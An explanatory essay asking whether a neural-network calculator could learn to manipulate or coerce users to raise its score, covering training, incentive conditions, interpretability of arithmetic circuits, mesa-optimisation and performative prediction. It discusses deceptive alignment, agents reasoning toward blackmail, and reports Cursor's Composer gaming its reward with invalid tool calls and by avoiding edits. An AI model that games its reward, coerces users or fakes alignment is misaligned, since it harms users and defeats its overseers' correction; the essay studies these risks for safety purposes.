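# Whether a neural network in a calculator program could learn to coerce its users to improve its performance

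## The question and the four conditions for coercion to be learned

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Engineers train it by repeatedly scoring its outputs and adjusting it to improve the score. When a network serves the public, its score often depends on what people do as well as on how good the outputs are. Researchers in AI safety, who study how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it, have therefore asked whether a network could learn to raise its score by influencing people instead of doing the task better. The question matters most for large systems such as chatbots and news feeds, but its parts are easier to see in a calculator, because nobody disputes the right answer to a sum.

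Suppose a company sells a calculator app with a neural network inside. The network receives a sum and outputs a number, and it has no other way to act. The company scores it on the share of answers that are correct. If it gets 99% of easy sums and 60% of hard ones right, and 30% of the sums are hard, it scores about 87%. If users stopped sending hard sums, its score would rise to 99% without the network getting any better at arithmetic.

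Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe the same two possibilities for a system that recommends articles and is scored on how well it predicts clicks. Its score can rise because its predictions improve or because its users become easier to predict. They regard the second route as a kind of cheating that the designers never ruled out, because the designers specified the score but not how to achieve it. Whether a calculator network could take that route, or even go as far as threatening people, depends first on how training works.

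### How training works

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a neural network as layers of connected nodes, where each connection has a strength, or weight. The weights are numbers that hold everything the network has learned. Training changes them, and it requires a measure of how wrong an output is, called the loss, and a method for reducing that loss.

The usual method is gradient descent, which Google's *Linear regression*, part of an introductory course, presents as a loop that calculates the loss, finds the direction in which to move the weights so that the loss falls, moves them a little, and repeats until the loss hardly falls any more. A toy calculator with a single weight w illustrates this. Its output is w × (a + b), so the correct weight is 1. If w starts at 0.9, the output for 7 + 5 is 10.8. With squared error as the loss, the loss is 1.2² = 1.44. The slope of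 the loss with respect to w is 2 × (10.8 − 12) × 12 = −28.8, so increasing w slightly reduces the loss. Increasing w by 0.001 times the size of the slope brings it to 0.9288, the output to about 11.15 and the loss to about 0.73. Large networks do the same with billions of weights at once. The user plays no part in this calculation, since the step depends on the error in this one answer and not on what the person types next.

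That example was supervised learning, meaning training on questions paired with correct answers. Google's *What is Machine Learning?* compares it to a student who studies old exams with the answers attached. In reinforcement learning there need be no answer key. The system acts, receives reward or penalty, and training adjusts it to earn more reward. (From here on, "score" covers both loss and reward.)

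Reinforcement learning can also credit an action for later rewards. Designers commonly multiply the next reward by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, the one after that by γ², and so on, then add them all to the current reward. Suppose a deliberately wrong answer loses the calculator one point but makes the user stop asking hard sums permanently. Each later question then brings an expected 0.99 points instead of 0.60, a gain of 0.39. With γ = 0.9, the future gains add up to 0.39 × 9, or about 3.5 points, which outweighs the lost point. A learner with γ = 0 is called *myopic* because it is trained only on the immediate score of each output, so the future gains don't count and the wrong answer is simply a loss.

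After training, a network's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use, so it does not learn from the questions it answers or from users who give up on it. But developers often collect feedback after release and use it to train the network further, so a product can alternate between use and training for years.

### Changing people, manipulating them, coercing them

Four different claims about the calculator are easy to confuse: that it changes what its users do, that it manipulates them, that it coerces them, and that it has the goal of coercing them.

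The network can easily change what users do. If it is bad at long division, people who need that will go elsewhere, the remaining sums will be easier, and the score will rise. Krueger and colleagues call this *auto-induced distributional shift*, a change in a system's future inputs caused by its own outputs. It can happen because different people use the product or because the same people change their habits. The shift is not bad in itself. A system that warns drivers of an imminent crash is meant to make its own predictions false by getting drivers to brake.

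Manipulation is narrower. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) contrasts it with rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons and succeeds only if they hold up to the person's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. An app would be persuading its users if it truthfully warned them that its answers to long divisions are unreliable, but manipulating them if it made up a statistic about how few people ever need long division.

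Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure that stops short of coercion. Each group handles some cases well and misses others. Here, manipulation means changing what people believe, want or do in ways that bypass or distort their judgement, which leaves room for all three.

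Coercion, unlike manipulation, can leave a person's judgement intact. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation leaves the options alone and perverts the way the person decides. A victim of coercion may reason well and comply because every other option has become unacceptable. The most influential analysis is Robert Nozick's from 1969, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* sets out in simplified form. For P to coerce Q out of doing something, P must aim to stop Q doing it and must communicate that doing it will bring a consequence Q would rather avoid. Q must find this credible and refrain at least partly for that reason. If an app can be said to aim at something, one that displayed "If you do another long division, your saved work will be deleted" would meet every condition when a user believed the message and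 stopped for that reason.

A threat also has to make the person worse off than some baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide whether a proposal is a threat or an offer. Nozick's example was a slave owner who beats a slave regularly and one day proposes to skip the beating in return for a task. That is an offer compared with what usually happens but a threat compared with what ought to happen, and most people would say the slave acts under coercion. The same problem would arise with a calculator that had for months withheld answers to hard problems until the user sent ten easy sums. Users might come to expect this, but they would still be sending the sums to get answers they were owed, so what ought to happen is the better baseline for judging software too.

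A network that outputs only numbers could come closest to coercing its users by punishing them. It would answer easy sums wrongly whenever the user had recently sent a hard one, until the user learned to stop sending hard ones. To do this, the network would need a record of earlier sums, and the behavior fits poorly with Nozick's condition that the coercer communicate a claim. It would still pressure the user by making refusal worse for them, which is the core of coercion.

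### Four axes for judging a case

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, sort notions of manipulation along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

Informally, a system has an *incentive* for a behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward or lowers its loss during training. More exactly, it has an incentive to control a variable, such as the difficulty of users' sums, if a causal diagram contains a path from the system's output through that variable to its score. An incentive is not sufficient for manipulation, because a system may never act on it. It is not necessary either, because a network with random weights could in principle manipulate someone by luck, and a language model can pick up manipulative phrases from the human writing it learned to imitate.

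Carroll and colleagues deliberately define *intent* in a minimal way. A system has it if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how a behaviour affects some objective, with no claim about consciousness or moral status. A definition of manipulation that leaves out intent would count a random slip during training, but one that includes it requires a way to measure intent, and there is no agreed method. The Stanford entry on manipulation discusses a hard case, an algorithm that tries many versions of an interface and keeps whichever raises some target behaviour. Some philosophers would say it manipulates without intent, some that it manipulates only in a looser sense, and some would trace the fault to careless designers. The calculator question does not depend on resolving this disagreement, since on any of these views the selection process has favoured an influence on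 people because it worked.

*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues use it to distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. In their account, someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't. But nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are usually obvious, and people ordinarily call them manipulation, so covertness seems to be a common feature of manipulation rather than a test for it.

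Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of *harm* from manipulation. They hold that the process always does some harm, because it fails to respect a person's own deliberation, while the outcome is harmful only if the person changes course and is worse off for it. They measured the two separately in nine studies with 10,101 participants. Some discussed public policy, finance or health with a Google language model, while a control group only read information cards on the topic. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how far people changed their beliefs or behaviour. If a network is trained on a score that depends on what users do, a manipulative tactic that does not change their behaviour will not raise the score.

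### What has to be true for training to produce it

A thought experiment about an image classifier by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gives two requirements for an algorithm to become manipulative. The algorithm must gain an advantage from manipulation, and it must be able to learn to manipulate, which means that its training must include situations where manipulation is advantageous. The four conditions below keep the first requirement and split the second into three, because different design features control each part. They are the test for every case that follows.

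| Condition | What has to hold | In the calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff | The score would rise if people behaved differently | The score goes from 87% to 99% if hard sums stop arriving |
| Channel | The system's outputs can affect what people do | A bad answer to a long division can put a user off long divisions |
| Feedback | Training credits an output with the later rise in score that it caused | Next month's higher score reinforces the weights behind today's off-putting answer |
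| Reach | The behaviour lies within what the system can express and what training can find | One number can discourage a user but cannot spell out a threat |

Payoff, channel and feedback form a chain in which an output changes a user, the changed user raises the score, and the higher score changes the weights. If any link is missing, training cannot favour the output for its effect on the user. Reach determines how far the influence can go. It is the condition that most separates coercion from milder influence, because a credible threat is much more elaborate than a discouraging answer.

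Krueger and colleagues use terms for incentives that closely match these conditions. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training experience, would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance; otherwise it is *hidden*. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it performs the behaviour. Roughly, payoff and channel make an incentive present, feedback reveals it, and reach determines whether the learner pursues it.

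In the calculator, the incentive to drive off people with hard sums is present from the start, but supervised learning on one answer at a time hides it. Suppose the company also runs several versions of the network, compares their scores each month and copies the best. This second process, called an outer loop, compares versions over a long enough period for the departure of users with hard sums to affect the scores. It may therefore reveal the incentive even though nobody has changed how the score is defined. Krueger and colleagues ran small experiments to show that this can happen. A version that scores better by driving users away might still not appear if the network is too small or the training too short, or simply by chance.

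So a network may have shown no coercion for different reasons. If the incentive is absent, more training will not produce coercion. If the incentive is hidden, a change in the training procedure might. If it is revealed but training has not yet found the behaviour, a larger network or a longer run could be enough. Krueger and colleagues point out that hiding an incentive does not prevent the behaviour either. For example, a calculator that is bad at long division will still accidentally drive away the people who need it.

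All of this concerns behaviour that training selects, but a system that can plan may also arrive at coercion through its own reasoning. An AI agent, which is a model equipped with tools and software for pursuing goals over many steps, may work out during a task that pressuring a person would help, even if training never rewarded pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions blackmail among the things such agents could do. Myopic training is much weaker protection here, because the agent can connect a threat to its benefit by reasoning during use. The agent still needs something to gain, a person it can affect, and the means to make the threat.

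## A calculator network trained on a fixed set of sums

The simplest calculator network learns from a list of sums and correct answers that its makers prepare in advance. They train it until the loss stops falling, freeze the weights and put the network in the app. People start using it only after that, and nothing they do changes the weights.

### The loss and one step of training

For a list of N sums, the loss is the average

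L(w) = (1/N) × [ℓ₁(w) + ℓ₂(w) + … + ℓ_N(w)],

where w stands for all the weights and ℓ₁(w) is the loss on the first sum. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, train small networks on an average of this kind. Their list contains every sum of two numbers modulo 23, which means that counting starts again at 0 after 22. That makes 23 × 23 = 529 sums.

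Networks like this one give every possible answer a rating, and a standard formula turns the ratings into probabilities. The loss on a sum is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. A smaller example is arithmetic modulo 5, where 3 + 4 = 2. The simplest "network" for this is a lookup table in which each sum has its own five weights, which serve as the ratings for the answers 0 to 4. Suppose the weights for 3 + 4 give these answers probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The correct answer, 2, has probability 0.4, so the loss is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92.

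The slope of the loss for each weight is the probability of that answer, minus 1 if the answer is correct, so the slopes are 0.1, 0.2, −0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. A gradient step of size 1 subtracts them from the weights, which raises the correct answer's weight by 0.6 and lowers the others a little. The probability of answering 2 rises to 0.59 and the loss falls to 0.53. In a network with several layers, the ratings are not weights, so training works backwards from the same five slopes to find a slope for every weight.

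The calculation used two numbers, their correct sum, the current weights and a step size. Averaging over the whole list adds more sums but no new kind of quantity.

It helps to see what a term for users would look like if there were one. Let e be the average loss on easy sums, d the average loss on hard sums and h the share of hard sums. The overall loss is (1 − h) × e + h × d. Suppose that changing a weight could also change h, because different answers would attract different questions. Writing a dash for the slope with respect to that weight, the slope of the overall loss is

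(1 − h) × e′ + h × d′ + (d − e) × h′.

The first two terms reward better arithmetic. The third rewards driving hard sums away, and it can be large, since the app described earlier has d − e = 0.40 − 0.01 = 0.39, counted in wrong answers. But on a fixed list h is constant, so its slope h′ is zero and the third term vanishes, however large the gap between easy and hard sums.

The makers may well have copied the list from questions that people asked last year. In that case the list reflects people's habits, but the weights now in training can't alter those questions. The case is different if the company keeps collecting questions after release and trains on those too.

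### Testing for an incentive with a causal diagram

The algebra above is specific to gradient descent. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a test that applies to any way of finding good decisions. It represents a system's situation as a causal diagram, a set of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. One variable is the system's decision and at least one is its score. The paper's theorem, which is the exact form of the path test mentioned earlier, is that a diagram allows an incentive to control a variable X if and only if a directed path, one that follows the arrows, runs from the decision through X to the score. The paper calls such an incentive an *instrumental control incentive*, since controlling X would be a means to a better score.

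An optimal policy is a rule for making decisions that achieves the best possible expected score. In the definition behind the theorem, there is an incentive to control X if giving X the value it would have after some decision d, without letting d affect the score in any other way, would change the expected score under every optimal policy. The incentive cannot exist without a path, whatever the numbers are, but a path only guarantees that some choice of numbers would produce it, and the real system may not have those numbers.

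Everitt and colleagues note that their single-decision setting is adequate for supervised learning. In the calculator's diagram, the decision is the network's answer and the score is the training loss. Arrows run from the sum on the list to the correct answer and to the network's answer, and from both answers to the loss. Releasing the app adds an arrow from the network's answer to the questions users ask next. No arrow leads from those questions to the training loss, which the makers calculated on the list before anyone had the app. The network therefore has no incentive to control what users ask.

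The test requires both that X would be useful to control and that the system can control it. The difficulty of the sums on the list would be useful to control, since easier sums mean a lower loss, but the network's answers can't affect the list. The answers can affect users' later questions, but those questions don't affect the loss. More computing power might lower the loss by allowing a bigger network, but the makers chose the network's size before it produced any answers.

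An effect that does not influence the score does not count as an incentive, even if every optimal policy produces it. The loss of users who need long division is one such effect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), a later paper that uses the same kind of diagram, extends the test to intention. Under its definition, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome is instrumental in achieving its score. The loss of these users is an accident by that standard too.

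If the diagram used the app's monthly accuracy as the score instead of the training loss, there would be a path from the answers through the users to the score. The company may watch monthly accuracy closely, but no step of training uses it. Of the four conditions, the payoff is present, and so is the channel after release, but feedback is missing.

Such a test depends on an accurate diagram, and Everitt and colleagues say that the causal relationships must be known. They also say that the method can't compare the strength of different incentives and works poorly for relationships that change over time. A list described as "fixed" can still change. Suppose an engineer sees poor results on long division, deletes those sums and resumes training. Then a path runs from the network's answers through the engineer and the list to the loss. Each gradient step would still treat the current list as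 a constant, so this training would not reward the network for influencing the engineer, but the diagram alone would no longer rule out an incentive to do so.

### How trained networks add

What does such a network learn instead? Researchers can answer this in unusual detail, because arithmetic networks are small enough to take apart.

Much of the work goes back to *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network behind chatbots. They trained it on 30% of the sums modulo 113, about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got every sum it was trained on right but failed on most of the others. It became nearly perfect on sums it had never seen only after about 10,000 passes through the training set, a delayed jump that researchers call *grokking*.

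The network had learned to place numbers on a circle and add them by rotation. On a 12-hour clock, for example, you can add 8 + 7 by starting at 8 o'clock and moving forward 7 hours, to 3 o'clock.

1. Each number becomes an angle. An hour is 30°, so 8 becomes 240° and 7 becomes 210°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are −0.5 and −0.87 for 8, and −0.87 and −0.5 for 7.
2. Two identities from school trigonometry combine them. The cosine of the total is cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0. The sine is sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. These belong to an angle of 90°, which is 3 o'clock.
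3. Every possible answer gets a rating, the cosine of the gap between its own angle and 90°. The answer 3 gets 1, but 2 and 4 are close behind with 0.87.
4. The same calculation runs in parallel at another speed, say 150° per hour, and the network adds up the ratings. At this speed 3 again gets 1, while 2 and 4 get −0.87.

| Possible answer | Rating at 30° per hour | Rating at 150° per hour | Total |
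|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 12 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 or 7 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 10 or 8 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The correct answer leads by only 0.13 with one speed, but by 1 with two. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied relied on five speeds, or frequencies. When they removed those five, its performance fell to chance, and when they removed the other 95% of frequencies, it improved slightly. They also replaced its output with a weighted sum of cosines at the five frequencies, and the loss on unseen sums went down. This is strong evidence that the network uses this method, because substituting a description that missed something important should have made the results worse.

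They found that the circular method develops gradually while the network still relies on memorised answers. The sudden improvement comes later, when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removes the memorised answers. A later paper by He and colleagues explains more of the process in a two-layer network with 512 neurons, the units that make up a layer. Each neuron starts with several frequencies, and the one that begins strongest and best aligned comes to dominate the others. A single neuron gives a noisy signal, but the neurons together cover all 11 available frequencies, and their errors cancel in something like a majority vote.

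The circular method is widespread, but other methods are possible. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a network that does its sums with images. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier research which found that different training settings could lead to different mechanisms for the same task.

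Ordinary addition requires a more complex mechanism because digits carry. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) breaks it into subtasks such as adding a pair of digits, detecting a carry and using the carry in the next column. The transformers in *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) mastered the leading digit first and the units last, whereas people learn to start with the units. For multiplication, *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) located the carry inside a small transformer and showed that copying it from one calculation to another usually changed the digit as predicted. The three training runs of its main network got 89%, 80% and 78% of products exactly right, so a calculator network can contain an identifiable method and still be wrong quite often.

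Language models, which learn mainly from text, add in related ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got between 77% and 98% right. All three represent a number as a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. They appear to add by rotating the circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the helices of the two numbers, and they warn that this may be one of several methods.

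In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 chatbot model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59 by combining two calculations. One pathway estimates that the total is near 92. Another works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the 1, as children learn at school. They attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in text, but to do them in some other way. A model's account of itself is therefore poor evidence about what happens inside it, which matters to anyone checking a calculator for hidden aims.

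The newest of these studies found one adding mechanism behind several tasks. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues asked the model Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It uses the same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of their layer, for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. When the researchers copied the intermediate result from a question about months into a plain sum, the model usually produced the expected number. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) cautions that what people call "the" addition circuit is usually several mechanisms that interact.

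Everything these researchers traced concerns numbers: their size, last digits, carries and positions on a circle. None of it represents the person who wants the answer. This is good evidence that the small networks don't represent the user, because the description accounts for nearly all of their behaviour. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) reports a full verification of a transformer that adds whole numbers digit by digit. The evidence for language models is less complete. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captures only a small part of what happens in the model.

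### Could the network learn to search for a goal?

Training favours low loss, but it doesn't dictate how the network achieves it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) argues that training could produce a network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and that this goal might differ from the one the designers trained for. If that happened in a calculator, the missing term in the gradient would be less reassuring, because the network's own search could lead it to pressure users even if training had never rewarded doing so.

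Hubinger and colleagues call a system an *optimiser* if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective represented explicitly inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser, but the networks it produces are usually more like bottle caps. When such a network is also an optimiser, they call it a *mesa-optimiser*.

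The circular method of addition rates every possible answer and picks the highest-rated one, but the network computes all the ratings in one pass with a fixed formula. An image classifier rates possible labels in much the same way, and Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers are not in general optimisers. Their definition is imprecise, so someone could still call the method a search, but it would be a search over 113 numbers for the one that equals the sum, and none of those options is a way of influencing users.

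Search over plans and their consequences would be more worrying. Hubinger and colleagues describe features of the task and the training that make a network more likely to learn such search, and the most important is variety. They illustrate this with a deliberately crude model in which training has P units of optimisation to divide among N kinds of situation, each needing a different strategy. Using f(x) units to build a search procedure gives x units in every situation, so each situation gets (P − f(x))/N + x in total. Suppose P = 1,000, f(x) = 100 and x = 10. If there is only one kind of situation, fixed rules provide 1,000 units and the version with search provides 910, so search makes things worse. If there are 100 kinds, search helps, because fixed rules provide 10 units each and the version with search provides 9 + 10 = 19.

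Addition is close to the first case. One rule covers all the sums, even if there are billions of them. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about tic-tac-toe, which a program can play perfectly by following simple rules. They contrast it with chess and Go, where the best programs they knew of searched through possible moves.

Pressure towards compact solutions could also favour search. For a long enough maze, a general procedure for finding the way out is shorter to write down than the list of turns, so a training process biased towards short solutions might find the procedure even if it only ever saw one maze. Arithmetic networks do show this kind of pressure, as in grokking, but there a compact formula replaces the memorised answers. A planner that also had to work out the sum would need both the formula and the planning, so it would be less compact than the formula alone.

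Another factor is whether the task rewards predicting people. People plan, so a network that learns to model them may learn mechanisms it can reuse for its own planning. Training on a list of sums with correct answers doesn't reward predicting people. It would if the makers had used schoolchildren's answers, mistakes included, because modelling how children make mistakes would then lower the loss.

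The network's design also affects how likely it is to become an optimiser. Memory makes a complicated search easier because the network can store intermediate results, but a calculator that handles each sum afresh has no memory. Limits on computing time favour rules worked out during training over search during use. Gradient descent changes the network in small steps, so it will tend to miss a planner that is useless until most of its parts are in place. A lookup table like the one in the modulo 5 example can never be an optimiser, however long it trains.

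Neural networks can learn to plan. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected this mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) has since described how planning works inside a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which a careless move can make the level unsolvable. Claude 3.5 Haiku allows a more direct comparison because the same network plans when a task calls for it and looks up digits when it adds. Lindsey and colleagues found that when it writes a rhyming couplet, it often selects candidate rhymes before starting the second line and builds the line towards one of them. For 36 + 59, they found the two pathways and a memorised table of digit sums.

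Suppose a planner with its own goal appeared in the calculator anyway. Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about *deceptive alignment*, in which a network performs well in training only so that training will not change its goal. They give three conditions for it. The network must have a goal that extends beyond the current weight update. It must be able to model that training is selecting it for some objective, and have some idea of what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

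The calculator is unlikely to meet any of these conditions. Training scores each sum separately, so a goal that spans many updates does not improve the network's score. The network's only inputs are pairs of numbers, which do not describe training, the company or a release date. Hubinger and colleagues say a network could pick up facts about its objective through the updates if each fact improved its score, but it is hard to think of a fact about the company that would help a network add two numbers.

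Arguments about training cannot completely rule out strange behaviour outside the list, because the loss constrains the network only on the listed sums. Two networks could agree on every listed sum, and so have the same loss, but differ wildly elsewhere. Nothing in training favours a network that behaves strangely on other inputs, and weight decay tends to work against needless machinery, but neither fact makes such a network impossible.

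Anyone can test a small enough calculator network on every possible sum. For example, the network of He and colleagues trains on all 529 sums it could receive, so running the frozen network on each one shows its entire behaviour. If the network has no memory and no random element, it will give the same answer to the same sum no matter who asks or what they asked before, so it can't punish a user for having sent a hard sum earlier.

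### What more capacity would change

Checking every sum takes far more computation when the numbers are larger. Adding two numbers of up to five digits gives 10 billion possible questions, so engineers would test a sample. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) argues that examples are a poor guarantee of correctness when a network has even slightly more capacity than its task requires. Its networks for binary addition have only about 205,000 weights. Extra capacity therefore makes it harder to prove from a sample that a calculator is correct on every sum, and equally hard to prove that it doesn't behave oddly on untested ones.

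With more capacity, training can also find a wider range of methods. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to make learned search more likely, but only if the task favors it. For addition, extra neurons seem to make the same method more reliable. In experiments by He and colleagues, the clean pattern of frequencies appeared whenever the network was wide enough and properly trained.

The incentive does not depend on the network's size. When h′ is zero, the missing gradient term, (d − e) × h′, is zero even for a network with a trillion weights. The causal test is stronger because it covers optimal policies, which achieve the best score any network could. If there is no path through the user, even a perfect optimiser of the training loss gains nothing by influencing the user.

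Coercing users may even improve a larger network's performance less. If the network got hard sums right as often as easy ones, deterring users from entering hard sums would not raise its accuracy.

People can easily confuse greater capacity with other changes that often come with it. A company that upgrades its calculator may also give it a memory of each user's past questions, let it reply in sentences, or start training it on live results. A memory would let the network express the punishing pattern, and sentences would let it make threats. Training on live results could supply the missing feedback. The company could make any of these changes to a very small network, or enlarge the network a thousandfold without making any of them.

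## A calculator that keeps learning from its users

A network trained on a fixed list gains nothing by influencing people, because nothing they do affects its training. That changes once the company feeds data from the live app back into training. It could do this in three ways:

- **Retraining on logged sums.** Every month the company collects the sums that users entered, works out the correct answers and trains the network on them.
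- **Learning from each immediate score.** The app scores each answer as it appears and adjusts the weights slightly, with no regard to what the user does next.
- **Learning from whole histories.** The company uses reinforcement learning and credits each output with all the later scores from the same user.

Payoff and channel are present in all three, so the difference lies in feedback.

### Retraining on logged sums

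A prediction is *performative* if it influences the thing it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a customer to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A calculator can change which sums its users enter, though not the answers to those sums.

Let θ stand for the network's weights and D(θ) for the data that come in while a network with those weights is in use. Each round of retraining takes the data gathered under the old weights and finds the best new weights for them:

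θ_next = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ_old).

If retraining the network on the data it helped to create returns the same weights, the network is *performatively stable*, meaning that no other weights would do better on that data. A *performatively optimal* network, by contrast, has the lowest loss when the effect of the weights on the data is taken into account.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In one version, a forecast of 0.5 + θ for heads makes the true chance of heads 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2θ. A forecaster who starts at 0.5 (θ = 0) sees heads 70% of the time and raises the forecast to 0.70. This raises the true chance to 0.74, so the next forecast is 0.74, then 0.748, and the process settles at 0.75, where the forecast matches the true chance. A forecaster who takes the influence into account would forecast 0.83,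 although the true chance would then be only 0.77. The exaggeration makes the forecast less accurate but the coin more predictable, and the average squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833. Retraining never produces this exaggeration because it only fits each new forecast to the latest data, including any changes its earlier forecasts caused.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, call these two ways of predicting well *learning* and *steering*. A new network's loss on its own future data equals its loss on today's data plus the change in loss from shifting the data. Learning reduces the first part, and steering reduces the second. In the calculator, steering corresponds to the gradient term (d − e) × h′. This term was zero on a fixed list, and it is zero here too because each round treats the month's log as one. *Performative Power* (2022) adds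 that a firm whose predictions strongly influence people can do well by steering them towards the data it prefers, but it would have to optimise for that, and plain retraining doesn't.

The data can still drift a long way. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) simulated a service whose users leave when it serves them badly. In each round, every group gained 1,000 users and lost a share equal to the service's error rate for that group. Suppose the same rule holds for a calculator that gets 80% of hard sums and 98% of easy ones right. The group with hard sums settles at 5,000 users, where the 20% who leave match the 1,000 who join, and the group with easy sums settles at 50,000. If the groups start out equal in size and every user asks the same number of questions, overall accuracy rises from 89% to about 96% without any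 improvement in the network's arithmetic.

Retraining can then widen the gap, since a network with limited capacity is now trained on ten easy sums for every hard one. The simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues began with two equal-sized groups with similar accuracy. Chance fluctuations made one group slightly smaller, retraining favoured the other, and on most runs the smaller group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. Giving extra weight to the examples with the highest loss kept accuracy at about 80%.

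Hashimoto and colleagues also collected feedback from 1,000 people who retyped tweets in African-American or Standard American English using an autocomplete system. They fed this feedback into a simulation, in which the extra weighting raised the share of African-American English users who would stay from 0.70 to 0.85. Because the departures over time were simulated, this is better evidence for the mechanism than for how fast it would act in a real product.

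A company that looks only at its logs could easily miss the drift. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data there never contradict the model. The calculator's log would show 96% accuracy and few hard sums, and the company might conclude that it has a good product whose users rarely need long division.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and curved enough and people's reactions to the model are weak enough in comparison, and that it can fail to converge if any of these conditions is missing. A neural network's loss generally isn't curved enough as a function of its weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore treats people as reacting to the network's predictions instead of its weights. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), an overview of the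 field, says that repeated retraining can reach stable points for neural networks too.

### Learning from each immediate score

Updating after every answer speeds up the drift but doesn't reward the network for causing it, because each update still depends only on the current answer. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves more generally that a learner ends up performatively stable, like the forecaster who settled at 0.75, if its long-run average loss is no worse than that of the best fixed model on the same stream of data.

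It can be hard to make a learner ignore the later effects of its actions. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. Defecting always earns more in the current round, while cooperating improves the next one. They set the discount rate to zero, so the agent should consider only the current round and always defect. But agents trained with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the reward each action brings, sometimes learned to cooperate.

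A calculator could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose it can attach a discouraging message to an answer, which lowers the score by 0.05 points, and the learner keeps one average score for answers with the message and one for answers without it. In periods with many messages, most users have switched to easy sums, so the average with the message is close to 0.98 − 0.05 = 0.93. In periods with few messages, users enter hard sums, and the average without the message is near 0.80. The message therefore appears to raise scores, although it lowers the score of every answer it is attached to. Comparing scores only between sums of equal difficulty would correct this error.

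A network trained on immediate scores can also learn tricks that raise its score right away. Cursor, a company that makes AI tools for programmers, retrains its coding model Composer on users' reactions as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two tricks that Composer learned in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The training process originally threw out any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid requests as failures. It changed the reward to fix the second after monitoring showed that the model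 was making fewer and fewer edits.

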